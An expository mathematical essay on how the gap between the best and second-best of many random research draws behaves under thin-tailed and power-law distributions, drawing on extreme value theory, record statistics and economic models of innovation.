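# The gap between the best and second-best discovery under thin and heavy tails

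## Research as repeated draws from a distribution

Economists who study invention often model research as a series of random draws from a probability distribution. Each draw represents one attempt at a new drug, crop variety or algorithm, and the number drawn is the value of the outcome. The gap between the best and second-best outcomes can then be studied with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The gap depends mostly on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the chance of exceeding a value x falls as x grows.

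The approach goes back at least to the 1970s. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treated applied research as a search in a given distribution and basic research as the activity that shifts the distribution. In Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers sample possible production techniques, and the technological frontier consists of the best techniques found so far. In Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the draws are "recipes", or combinations of existing ingredients. Most combinations may be bad, but that hardly matters in the model because producers use only the best one.

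### The best and the second best of 1,000

Suppose that 1,000 teams each make one attempt, and that their results are independent draws from the same distribution. Let M₁ be the largest result, M₂ the second largest, and so on down to M₁₀₀₀. Statisticians call these ordered values order statistics. The lead is M₁ − M₂, the lead ratio is M₁ divided by M₂, and the maximum's share is M₁ divided by the sum of all 1,000 values.

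If the best draw is worth 100, the second best 50 and the other 998 together 9,850, then the lead is 50 and the lead ratio is 2. The sum is 10,000, so the maximum's share is 1%. (The lead ratio and the share make sense only if values are positive and zero really means "worth nothing". The lead needs neither condition.)

If each team makes one attempt, the gap between the best and second-best results is also the winning team's margin over its nearest rival. A team that makes many attempts may hold both of the top two results, and its margin over the next team is then larger than that gap.

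### Four tails

The table compares four standard distributions. The logarithm of a lognormal value follows a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law, and here it starts at x = 1.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding x | x = 5 | x = 10 | x = 20 | Level that 1 draw in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | about e^(−x²/2) / (2.5x) | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | 3.1 |
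| Exponential (mean 1) | e^(−x) | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | 6.9 |
| Lognormal | chance that a standard normal draw exceeds ln x | 1 in 19 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 730 | 22 |
| Pareto (α = 2) | x^(−2) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 32 |

On average, one of the 1,000 draws exceeds the level in the last column, which makes that level a rough guide to the value of the best draw.

Under the exponential, each further unit of x multiplies the chance of a draw above x by the same factor, about 0.37. The normal tail falls faster, with each further unit reducing the chance by a larger factor than the unit before. Under a Pareto, each doubling of x multiplies the chance by the same factor. With α = 2, that factor is a quarter, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The lognormal tail falls faster than the Pareto but more slowly than the exponential. Far out, each further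 unit reduces the chance by a smaller factor than the unit before, but each doubling reduces it by a larger factor than the doubling before. A thin tail falls at least as fast as an exponential, so the normal and the exponential both have thin tails. A heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, as the lognormal and the Pareto do.

The lognormal and Pareto tails are easy to confuse over a moderate range. The chance of exceeding 10 is almost the same under both. The chance of exceeding 100 is about 1 in 485,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 10,000 under the Pareto, but someone with a few hundred observations will rarely see a value that large under either.

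Whether a tail is heavy or thin also depends on the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms turns a Pareto distribution into an exponential one and a lognormal into a normal one. If one person scores programs by speed and another scores the same programs by the logarithm of speed, the first can correctly find a heavy tail and the second a thin one. Any claim about a big lead therefore needs to specify the scale used.

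### Three limit families

The largest of many draws has a counterpart to the central limit theorem. Take the best of n draws, subtract a suitable number aₙ and divide by a suitable number bₙ. If the distribution of the result settles down to a stable shape as n grows, the shape can only be one of three. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, match each shape to its tails:

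- Unbounded tails that fall faster than any power law lead to the Gumbel law, in which the chance that the rescaled maximum stays below z is exp(−e^(−z)).
- Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet law, with the chance exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z.
- Distributions with a hard upper limit, if they approach it like a power, lead to the Weibull law.

The Gumbel family contains the lognormal, the exponential and the normal. Jones points out that it also includes distributions with still thinner tails, such as the Gompertz, which demographers use for lifespans. Their maxima have the same limiting shape, but the scale differs. For tails of the form e^(−x^δ), Majumdar and colleagues find that the spread bₙ of the maximum grows with n when δ is below 1, stays constant when δ = 1 (the exponential case), and shrinks when δ is above 1. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine explains in *Extreme value statistics of strongly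 correlated systems* (2019) that this spread also sets the scale of the gaps between the top few draws. So whether the lead grows or shrinks as more teams join can't be determined just from knowing that a distribution belongs to the Gumbel family.

Majumdar and colleagues describe convergence to the theorem's limit laws as extremely slow, so slow that the laws rarely appear cleanly in simulations or experiments, and 1,000 draws is not a large number for this purpose. Some distributions also belong to none of the theorem's families. Jones gives the example of a value whose logarithm is Pareto, for which no choice of subtraction and division makes the maximum converge to a limit law.

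Authors use α and γ differently. Here α is the tail index. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−α), and the probability density falls like x^(−(1+α)). A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it when α = 1 and divides that chance by eight when α = 3. Many statisticians use the inverse, γ = 1/α, because one formula then covers all three families: γ is positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel and negative for bounded tails. A larger γ means a heavier tail, and α = 2 is equivalent to γ = 0.5. *Some Results on Joint Record Events* (Falk, Khorrami Chokami and Padoan, 2017) uses α for the quantity called γ here, so a larger α in that paper means a heavier tail.

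### The lead is also the size of the next step

If the 1,000 teams report one after another instead of all drawing at once, a draw is a record when it beats every earlier draw. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) use symmetry to calculate how often records occur. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the largest of them, so the nth draw has a 1/n chance of being a record. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows only logarithmically, as *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (2013) notes. The sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 draws and about 14.4 for a million.

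That argument doesn't depend on the tail, so records arrive at the same rate whether the values are normal or Pareto, provided there are no ties. The tail does affect how much each record improves on the last. Jones proves a related result for when the current best is known after K draws. The probability that the next draw beats it is approximately ε/K, where ε is a random number with mean 1 whose distribution doesn't depend on the distribution of the draws.

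When draw n sets a record, the old best drops to second place, so the record jump equals the lead, the difference between the best and second best of the n draws so far. The jump also has the same distribution as the lead among any n draws, including the many cases in which the latest draw was not a record, but this needs an argument.

If the n values are written on cards and shuffled, the shuffle decides which card comes last but doesn't change the gap between the top two values. Learning that the highest card came last therefore gives no information about that gap. In general, the ranks of independent draws are independent of their ordered values, a fact for which Falk and colleagues cite the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. They use it to prove that a record set at draw n has the same distribution as the largest of n draws. The same reasoning, applied to the top two values together, shows that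 the record jump has the same distribution as the lead.

The gap between the best and second-best of n draws therefore measures both the leading team's margin over its nearest rival when n teams have drawn and how far the frontier moves if the nth draw advances it. This means that a tail that produces large leads also produces large jumps in the frontier.

The equality holds at a given draw number, but not necessarily across draws. Between records, the lead can only shrink, because the best draw stays the same while later draws may land between it and the runner-up. The current lead is therefore at most the jump that set the latest record. Looking back over a list of past records also introduces a selection effect. Falk and colleagues show that learning that a particular later draw was also a record changes the distribution of an early record. The early record then tends to be lower than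 an ordinary record at the same draw, since a low record is easier to beat. The later record's distribution doesn't change.

### Two meanings of "lumpy", two pictures of progress

Writers on technology often ask whether progress is lumpy, a word that covers two different things. The economist Robin Hanson uses it for both in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Lumpy progress there arrives in fewer and larger packages, and the worry is that a team that finds a big lump might jump far ahead of the others. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* contrasts large chunks with a slower and steadier stream.

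The claim that innovation comes in fewer and larger packages concerns the maximum's share, the fraction of total value that comes from the largest draw. Jumping far ahead concerns the lead, the gap between the largest draw and the second largest. In the example where the top two draws are worth 100 and 50 and the rest total 9,850, the largest is worth twice the second but only 1% of the total. Conversely, if two draws are worth 1,000 and 990 and the other 998 total 10, the largest holds half of all the value but leads by only about 1%. Hanson's main evidence, that most of the value in innovation comes from many small innovations, supports a small maximum's share but doesn't show that leads are small.

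Whether the best draw or the sum of draws matters depends on how discoveries combine. In the models of Kortum and Jones, the frontier for any one product is the best draw, so lower draws add nothing and progress comes only in jumps, when a new draw beats the record. A faster sorting algorithm fits this picture because it replaces the old one. Hanson's account of many small innovations suggests that the frontier is instead the sum of all draws, as when a factory accumulates a thousand separate savings. Progress then looks smooth unless the largest draw makes up a large share of the total.

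Real technologies mix the two. Jones averages over a very large number of products, each with its own best recipe, so the economy grows smoothly even though each product advances by jumps. The first nuclear bomb, an example from a comment under the Overcoming Bias post, fits neither picture. Many improvements each added nothing to the maximum yield until their combination raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. The size of that jump came from a threshold and could not have been predicted from the distribution of the individual improvements.

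### Where real research departs from the model

Real researchers are neither independent nor identical, so the model is best treated as a benchmark. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* discusses "multiples", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for discoveries that several people make separately. According to the paper, they occur because much of the knowledge behind further advances is public, as are many of the problems and possible ways to attack them. Teams that read the same papers and try the same approach will tend to succeed or fail together.

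The independent-draw model still holds approximately when draws are weakly dependent. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine notes that if the correlation between draws dies away over a range of ζ draws, n of them behave like roughly n/ζ independent ones. A thousand teams in clusters of ten would count as about a hundred independent teams. Luck that lifts every team by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the best and second best, since it raises both equally. No general theory exists for strong dependence, and Majumdar and colleagues give exact results only for particular cases.

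Differences between teams are harder to set aside. The card-shuffling argument requires every order of the draws to be equally likely, which fails if basic research shifts the distribution upward over time, as Evenson and Kislev supposed. Later draws then set records more often than the 1/n rule predicts, and the jumps partly reflect the shift. Unequal resources also complicate comparisons between rivals. A laboratory with ten times the budget of any competitor may hold a wide lead even in a field where luck has a thin tail, so the size of the lead alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from resources or a heavy tail.

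## The lead of the best draw under tails thinner than a power law

The exponential distribution is a good starting point because every gap between its ranked draws has an exact formula. As more teams join, the lead shrinks if the tail is thinner than the exponential's and grows if it is heavier.

### Exponential draws

An exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if a draw exceeds y, its excess over y has the same distribution as a fresh draw, however large y is. When the mean is 1, the chance of exceeding y is e^(−y) and the chance of exceeding y + t is e^(−(y+t)). The chance that a draw above y is also above y + t is the second divided by the first, or e^(−t), which doesn't depend on y.

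Suppose that n teams each draw once from this distribution, and rank the draws from lowest to highest. All n draws exceed x with probability e^(−nx), so the lowest draw is exponential with mean 1/n. By memorylessness, the amounts by which the other n − 1 draws exceed the lowest are independent draws from the original distribution, so the gap between the lowest and second-lowest draws has mean 1/(n − 1). The same argument applies to each later gap. Only one draw lies above the second-best, so its lead is exponential with mean 1.

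Adding up the distances gives the best draw:

M₁ = Z₁/n + Z₂/(n − 1) + … + Zₙ₋₁/2 + Zₙ

Here the Z's are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and the two sides have the same distribution. Rényi published this representation in 1953, and *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables* (2013) calls it a cornerstone of the theory of order statistics. The representation implies that the lead has the same distribution as a single draw for every n. The gap between second and third has mean 1/2, and the k-th gap from the top has mean 1/k. The best draw has mean 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n.

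| Teams (n) | Average best | Average second best | Average lead | Average lead as a share of average best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 6.49 | 1 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 12.09 | 11.09 | 1 | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of teams adds about 2.3 to the average best and second-best draws, so the average lead does not change. The lead in any one contest varies as much as a single exponential draw, with about a 10% chance of falling below 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 3. One contest is therefore very weak evidence about the average lead.

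The rising bar argument also works for unequal teams. *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables* covers this case with a more general version of the formula. If each team has its own mean, the last draw above the bar belongs to the winner, and by memorylessness its remaining distance has the winner's mean. Suppose nine teams have mean 1 and a tenth, better-resourced team has mean 2. The tenth team wins 28% of the time, compared with 10% if all were equal, and the expected lead rises from 1 to 1.28.

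### A formula for the expected lead

For other distributions, let F(x) be the chance that a draw is at most x. A level x lies between the second-best and the best draw when exactly one draw exceeds it. Any of the n draws can be the one above, and the other n − 1 must all be below, so the probability is n F(x)^(n−1) (1 − F(x)). Adding up this probability over all levels gives the average length of the gap:

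expected lead = ∫ n F(x)^(n−1) (1 − F(x)) dx

The integral is easier to interpret with the failure rate, r(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)), where f is the probability density. The name comes from engineering, where r(x) is the rate at which machines that have survived to age x break down. Statisticians also call it the hazard rate. Since n F^(n−1) f is the density of the best draw, the expected lead is the average of 1/r(M₁), so it depends on how quickly the tail falls off at the value of the best draw.

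Adding teams pushes the best draw upward, so the expected lead falls with every added team if the failure rate rises with x, and grows if the failure rate falls with x. Both results hold exactly for small n as well as large. *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate* (2019) points out that the expected lead can also fall steadily when the failure rate doesn't always rise.

The same work solves the case of exponential draws with a ceiling, where any value above the ceiling is recorded as the ceiling. The expected lead equals the expected lead without a ceiling multiplied by the chance that no team reaches it. With mean 1 and a ceiling at 10, the expected lead is 0.96 for 1,000 teams and 0.01 for 100,000, because with 100,000 teams several usually tie at the ceiling. A scoring scale with a maximum can therefore nearly eliminate a lead that would otherwise stay constant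 as the number of teams grows.

When n is large, a good approximation avoids the integral. Let q be the value that a single draw exceeds with chance 1/n, which serves as the typical best. Within the Gumbel family, 1/r changes little over the range where the best draw usually falls, so the expected lead is close to 1/r(q). Because 1 − F(q) = 1/n, this equals

1 / (n f(q))

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, needed this quantity to work out how much firms can charge, and give a shorter heuristic argument. The best draw should be near the value that a draw exceeds with chance 1/n, and the second best near the value for chance 2/n. A straight-line approximation to the distance between them gives 1/(n f(q)). For exponential draws the actual distance is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the median lead, while the approximation gives 1, which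 happens to be the correct mean. Their proof also covers power-law tails with a finite mean, where the formula needs a correction factor.

Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine also describes the scale of the lead in the Gumbel family as the average amount by which draws above q exceed q. This average is asymptotically equal to 1/(n f(q)). When draws above q usually exceed it only slightly, the lead is small.

As shown earlier, the nth draw sets a record with chance 1/n, and when it does, the best rises on average by the expected lead. So the nth draw raises the average best by exactly the expected lead divided by n. Since ln n rises by about 1/n at the same step, the expected lead is approximately the rise in the average best per unit of ln n. Plotting the average best against the logarithm of the number of draws therefore shows how the lead changes. A straight line means a constant lead, a line that flattens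 means a shrinking lead, and a line that steepens means a growing one.

### Normal draws

The failure rate of a normal distribution keeps rising, and far out in the tail it is roughly x/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. The typical best of n draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, so the expected lead is about

σ / √(2 ln n)

The expected lead goes to zero as the number of teams grows, but very slowly. With σ = 1, its exact value is 0.54 for 10 teams, 0.29 for 1,000 and 0.20 for a million. Going from 10 teams to 1,000 nearly halves the lead, while going from 1,000 to a million reduces it by only about a third. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average lead of the best scorer over the second best is about 4.3 points among 1,000 people and about 3.0 among a million.

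These figures show that if research teams' results were normally distributed, the lead would shrink as more teams joined, but no realistic number of teams would bring it close to zero. In practice, the normal and exponential cases differ less than their limits suggest.

With a hard upper limit, the expected lead can shrink quickly or slowly as the number of teams, n, grows. If draws are uniform between 0 and 1, the lead is 1/(n + 1), so doubling the number of teams roughly halves it. Gabaix and colleagues include a distribution on the same interval whose tail is e^(−x/(1−x)). It belongs to the Gumbel family despite its limit, and its lead falls only like 1/(ln n)². At n = 1,000 the lead is about 0.016, roughly sixteen times the uniform one, because very few draws get near the limit and the top draws are farther apart.

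### Stretched-exponential draws

The stretched exponential has the tail exp(−x^b). Its failure rate is b x^(b−1) and its typical best is (ln n)^(1/b), which together give an expected lead of about

(1/b) (ln n)^(1/b − 1)

Like the spread of the maximum, the lead therefore grows with n when b is below 1 and shrinks when b is above 1. (With b above 1 the tail is thinner than an exponential, so the word "stretched" is then a misnomer.)

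With b = 2, the lead is about 0.19 for 1,000 teams and 0.13 for a million. With b = 1/2, the corresponding leads are about 14 and 28. In that second case, each draw is the square of an exponential draw, so the expected lead can be calculated exactly. It is 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is 15.0 for 1,000 teams, so the approximation there is about 8% too low.

The ratio of the lead to the typical best is 1/(b ln n), which falls toward zero as n grows, for every b. When b = 1/2, going from 1,000 teams to a million doubles the lead but quadruples the typical best, from 48 to 191.

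### Lognormal draws

The lognormal matters more for research than the other cases here, since the value of a project may well depend on many factors that multiply together. If the logarithm of a draw has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the approximate lead is the typical best multiplied by the lead of the underlying normal draws. For large n this is roughly

σ × (typical best) / √(2 ln n)

If σ = 1 and the median project is worth $1 million, the typical best of 1,000 projects is worth $22 million and the lead is about $6.5 million. With a million projects, the typical best is worth $116 million and the lead is about $23 million. The lead has grown by a factor of 3.6 but has fallen from 30% of the best to 20%. As the number of projects increases further, the lead grows without limit in dollars but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the best.

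The same lead shrinks on a logarithmic scale, where the draws are normal. The lead in dollars matters to a company that earns the difference in value between its product and its rival's. The logarithmic scale is more natural for measuring how many months of steady exponential progress separate two teams.

The approximation understates the mean here because a few very large leads raise the mean. The exact integral gives about 7.6 for 1,000 draws and 26 for a million. The closed formula that Gabaix and colleagues list for σ = 1, e^(√(2 ln n)) / √(2 ln n), is correct in the limit but inaccurate at realistic sample sizes, giving 11 for 1,000 draws. It's safer to calculate q and put it into 1/(n f(q)), or to evaluate the integral.

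The width σ can matter more than the number of draws. With σ = 2 instead of 1, the typical best of 1,000 draws is 483 times the median and the approximate lead is 287, or 59% of the best. Around that point the tail falls about as fast as a power law with α = 1.7. The lead of a wide lognormal eventually becomes a small fraction of the best, but with σ = 2 that takes far more than 1,000 draws.

### When the lead shrinks, settles or grows

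One conditional probability explains all these cases. If the second-best draw equals y, the best is a draw that exceeded y, so the lead is larger than t with probability (1 − F(y + t)) / (1 − F(y)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of each draw. As the number of draws n increases, y tends to increase. For exponential draws with mean 1, the ratio is always e^(−t). For normal draws, it goes to 0 for any fixed t > 0, so even a small fixed lead becomes unlikely. For lognormal draws, it goes to 1, so the lead will probably exceed any fixed size once n is large enough.

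Statisticians have used this behaviour to sort tails. Rojo and Ott (2010), in *Testing for Tail Behavior Using Extreme Spacings*, trace the idea to Schuster, who objected in 1984 that the usual classification puts the normal, the exponential and the lognormal in the same group. Schuster classified tails by the "extreme spacing", which is the lead under another name. In 1996 Rojo reached a sharper version through the ratio above. Provided that the failure rate has a limit far out in the tail, there are three possibilities:

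- If the failure rate goes to infinity, the lead tends to zero in probability. Normal tails are of this kind.
- If the failure rate goes to a positive constant θ, the distribution of the lead tends to an exponential with mean 1/θ. Exponential, logistic and gamma draws all behave this way.
- If the failure rate goes to zero, the lead tends to infinity in probability. Lognormal tails do this, as do stretched exponentials with b below 1 and all power laws.

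Rojo and Ott go on to build a statistical test on this classification.

"In probability" means that at any given large n, the lead is very likely to be small (or large). Rojo and Ott state that all three limits hold "almost surely", which would mean that in practically every sequence of draws the lead settles down as n grows. That claim is too strong. It can't be right for exponential tails, because the lead never settles on one value as new draws arrive.

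Astrauskas (2015) shows in *From Extreme Values of I.I.D. Random Fields to Extreme Eigenvalues* that, in an infinite sequence of exponential draws with mean 1, the lead repeatedly rises to about ln ln n and falls to about 1/ln n, where n is the number of draws so far. At a million draws, these values are 2.6 and 0.07. The lead falls this low when a new draw lands just below or just above the best so far.

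Such near ties can also interrupt a lead that typically grows. For a stretched exponential, the lead is roughly its usual size multiplied by the lead under an exponential tail. At its low points it is about (1/b) (ln n)^(1/b − 2), which goes to zero if b is between 1/2 and 1. The lead at a given large n is then probably big, but in any one sequence of draws the top two will keep returning to near ties. Astrauskas gives stronger conditions under which the lead almost surely grows without limit or almost surely vanishes. Lognormal tails and stretched exponentials with b below 1/2 meet the condition for growth, and normal tails meet the one for vanishing.

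Some tails have no limiting failure rate. Rojo and Ott give the example exp(−x − 0.75 sin x), whose failure rate swings between 0.25 and 1.75 forever. *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate* constructs a tail whose expected lead oscillates slowly between about 1 and 3 as n increases. These tails are artificial, but they show that the three cases don't cover every distribution.

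The failure rate also affects whether a strong runner-up goes with a small lead. For exponential draws, the lead is independent of the runner-up's value. *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (2012) proves that when the failure rate never falls, as with the normal distribution, the two are negatively associated, so an unusually high runner-up tends to come with a smaller lead.

The common claim that Gumbel tails give a constant lead is therefore true only for tails whose failure rate approaches a positive constant. The claim may have arisen from the special case in which the draws themselves follow the Gumbel law, as economists assume in the widely used logit model of consumer choice. The expected lead is then n ln(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.05 for 10 draws and quickly approaches 1. But a distribution can belong to the Gumbel family without having a tail like that of the Gumbel law.

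The distributions in this family do share the pattern of the gaps relative to one another. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2017), in *Spacings Around an Order Statistic*, prove that the top gaps, each multiplied by n f(q), tend to independent exponential variables with means 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Rényi's representation. A mild smoothness condition allows this choice of scale. So with enough draws, even from a normal or lognormal distribution, the lead is on average about twice the next gap, and its standard deviation is about equal to its mean.

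For Gumbel-family tails without an upper limit, the relative lead, which is the lead divided by the best draw, also shrinks toward zero as n grows. This doesn't happen under a power law. The table approximates the lead as 1/(n f(q)) and the typical best as q. The relative leads mean little for the normal because its zero is arbitrary.

| Distribution | Lead for large n | Lead, n = 1,000 | Lead, n = 1 million | Lead ÷ typical best, n = 1,000 | Lead ÷ typical best, n = 1 million |
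|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Normal (mean 0, σ = 1) | 1/√(2 ln n) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10% | 4% |
| Tail exp(−x²) | 1/(2√(ln n)) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 7% | 4% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14% | 7% |
| Tail exp(−√x) | 2 ln n | 14 | 28 | 29% | 14% |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | e^(√(2 ln n)) / √(2 ln n) | 6.5 | 23 | 30% | 20% |

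## The lead of the best draw under power-law tails

Under a power law, the best draw is a random multiple of the second best, and the distribution of that multiple depends on the tail index α but not on the number of teams. The lead therefore grows in proportion to the best draw as more teams join, whereas under normal, exponential and lognormal tails it becomes a smaller fraction of the best draw.

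### The lead ratio

A draw X from a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 exceeds x with probability x^(−α). Its natural logarithm exceeds y exactly when X exceeds e^y, which happens with probability (e^y)^(−α) = e^(−αy). So ln X has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

Taking logarithms leaves the order of the draws unchanged, so ln M₁ − ln M₂ is the lead among n exponential draws. By Rényi's representation, that lead has the same distribution as a single draw for every n. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, so the lead ratio M₁/M₂ exceeds r (for r of at least 1) with chance

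e^(−α ln r) = r^(−α)

The lead ratio therefore follows a Pareto distribution with the same α, however many teams take part. Jordanova and Stehlík (2019), in *Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails*, prove the general result for any two ranked Pareto draws. For example, the logarithm of the best draw divided by the tenth best has mean (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9)/α, or 2.83/α. With α = 2, the best draw is typically about four times the tenth best.

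Setting r^(−α) equal to one half gives a median lead ratio of 2^(1/α). *Theory of Financial Risk* derives the same ratio with a rougher argument. The k-th largest of n draws should be near (n/k)^(1/α), the value that a single draw exceeds with probability k/n. The largest draw should therefore be about 2^(1/α) times the second largest.

| Tail index α | Median lead ratio | Chance of a ratio above 2 | Chance of a ratio above 10 | Mean lead ratio | Growth of the typical lead when n rises 100-fold |
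|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 1.41 | 25% | 1% | 2 | 10 times |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% | infinite | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 71% | 32% | infinite | 10,000 times |

One observed lead is weak evidence about α. The probability density at a lead ratio of 2, where the best draw is twice as good as the second-best, is 0.25 when α is 1 or 2 and 0.19 when α is 3.

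The law r^(−α) is exact for a Pareto distribution that hasn't been shifted. Adding a constant to every draw changes the ratio of the top two, although multiplying every draw by a constant doesn't. For other distributions in the Fréchet family, the law holds in the limit of many draws. In that limit, according to Nagaraja and colleagues, the best and second-best draws, divided by the typical best, behave like Z₁^(−1/α) and (Z₁ + Z₂)^(−1/α), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The fraction Z₁/(Z₁ + Z₂) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the ratio of the two draws again exceeds r with chance r^(−α).

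*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the exponent of the probability density, so a tail with α = 2 there has α = 1 here.

### The expected lead is 1/α of the expected best

Rényi's representation also gives the expected values. The logarithm of the best draw is a sum of independent terms Z/(αk), one for each k from 1 to n, so the best draw itself is a product of n independent factors. The k-th factor has mean αk/(αk − 1) if αk is above 1. For α above 1, the expected best is therefore

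α/(α − 1) × 2α/(2α − 1) × 3α/(3α − 1) × … × nα/(nα − 1)

The second-best draw is the same product without the k = 1 factor, because that factor is the lead ratio. The expected second best is then (α − 1)/α times the expected best, so the expected lead is exactly 1/α of the expected best for every n ≥ 2. That fraction is a third at α = 3, a half at α = 2, and about 91% at α = 1.1.

The failure rate leads to the same rule. The expected lead is the average of one over the failure rate at the best draw. For a Pareto distribution the failure rate is α/x, so the expected lead is the average of M₁/α.

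For large n the product is close to Γ(1 − 1/α) × n^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The expected best, second best and lead all grow like n^(1/α). (Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine prints the scale as n^(−α), which would shrink as n grows and looks like a misprint in the thesis.) With α = 2, the formula is √(πn):

| Teams (n) | Expected best | Expected second best | Expected lead | Median lead |
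|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 89 | 89 | 33 |

With a hundred times as many teams, every entry is ten times as large. The median lead is well below the mean because a few contests end with enormous leads. For the same reason, the shortcut 1/(n f(q)) underestimates the mean lead under a power law. It gives q/α, where q is the typical best, and omits the factor Γ(1 − 1/α), which is 1.77 at α = 2.

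The growth is very sensitive to α. *Theory of Financial Risk* compares the largest of 10,000 draws under two power laws with the same scale. The largest draw is on the order of 450 with α = 1.5 and a hundred million with α = 0.5.

The 1/α rule also explains the 59% relative lead found earlier for 1,000 lognormal draws with σ = 2. The local tail index at x is x times the failure rate at x. Near the typical best of those draws, this index is about 1.7, and 1/1.7 is about 59%.

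### Infinite expected leads

When α is 1 or less, the k = 1 factor has an infinite mean, and so do the best draw and the lead. The median lead ratio is still finite, at 2 when α = 1 and 4 when α = 0.5.

When α = 1, the lead ratio has an infinite mean even though large ratios are rare. The ratio falls between 1 and 2 with chance 1/2, between 2 and 4 with chance 1/4, between 4 and 8 with chance 1/8, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before, but its ratios are twice as large, so every range adds the same amount to the mean, about 0.69, and the total grows without limit. When α = 2, each range is only a quarter as likely as the one before, so the ranges add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, for a mean of 2.

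For α between 0.5 and 1, the best draw has an infinite mean but the second best has a finite one, because its tail index is 2α rather than α. The formulas for ranked Pareto draws in *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (2013) give a density that falls like x^(−(1+α)) for the best draw and like x^(−(1+2α)) for the second best. A very high second-best value needs two extreme draws in the same contest, which is much rarer than getting one.

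If the mean lead is infinite, the average lead in a sample doesn't settle down as more contests are added, because every so often one new lead outweighs all the earlier ones.

Real quantities usually have an upper limit, so their expected leads are finite, but when α is at or below 1, those expected leads depend on where the power law stops. If α = 1 and no lead ratio can exceed 1,000, the mean ratio is 7.9. Raising the limit to one million raises the mean to 14.8. With α = 0.5, the same change raises the mean from 62 to 1,999. The median is the same under either limit, so it is the better summary for tails this heavy.

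*Theory of Financial Risk* also describes power laws with a cutoff, beyond which the tail declines exponentially. Such a tail belongs to the Gumbel family. While the best draws stay below the cutoff, the lead grows roughly as it would under a power law. Once they pass it, the lead settles towards a constant size.

### Dependent gaps

For the Gumbel family, the gaps between the top few draws become independent as the number of draws grows. Nagaraja and colleagues show that for the Fréchet family, neighbouring gaps remain dependent however many draws there are. The lead also depends on the value of the second-best draw.

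The logarithms of Pareto draws are exponentially distributed, so the gaps between successive logarithms are independent. Converting back to the original values turns the gap between the top two logarithms into a ratio, so the best draw is the second best multiplied by an independent factor. If the second-best draw equals y, the expected lead is therefore y/(α − 1), which is proportional to y.

A wide gap between the second- and third-best draws tends to go with a wide gap between the best and second-best. Suppose α = 2 and the third-best draw is 10. If the second-best is 12, it beats the third by 2, and the best draw's expected lead over the second-best is 12. If the second-best is 40, it beats the third by 30, and the expected lead is 40.

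In the Gumbel family, the failure rate barely changes over the range where the top few draws usually fall, so the position of the second-best draw has almost no effect on the size of the lead. Under a power law, the failure rate halves whenever x doubles, and top draws often differ by a factor of two.

The dependence between the gaps matters when there are only a few contests to study. In the original units, a single high second-best draw enlarges both the first and second gaps, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence about the tail. For Pareto draws, taking logarithms first makes the gaps independent.

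It also explains why the lead ratio has a much simpler distribution than the lead itself. The lead divided by the typical best tends to Z₁^(−1/α) − (Z₁ + Z₂)^(−1/α). Nagaraja and colleagues report that Pakes and Steutel found an equivalent expression in 1997 but saw no way to simplify it for any α.

### Levels and logarithms

The best Pareto draw's expected lead over the second best grows with n in the original units, or "levels", but stays constant in logarithms. With α = 2, going from 100 teams to 10,000 raises the expected lead from 8.9 to 89 in levels, while in natural logarithms it is 0.5 both times. Whether the draws count as "heavy-tailed" also depends on the scale of measurement.

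The choice of scale matters most when the scale is arbitrary, as with test scores. If nobody knows whether a ten-point gain near the top of a test is worth as much as one near the bottom, the distribution of scores can't show whether the underlying achievements have a heavy tail. The order of the draws is the same on every increasing scale, but the order alone doesn't show how large the leads are.

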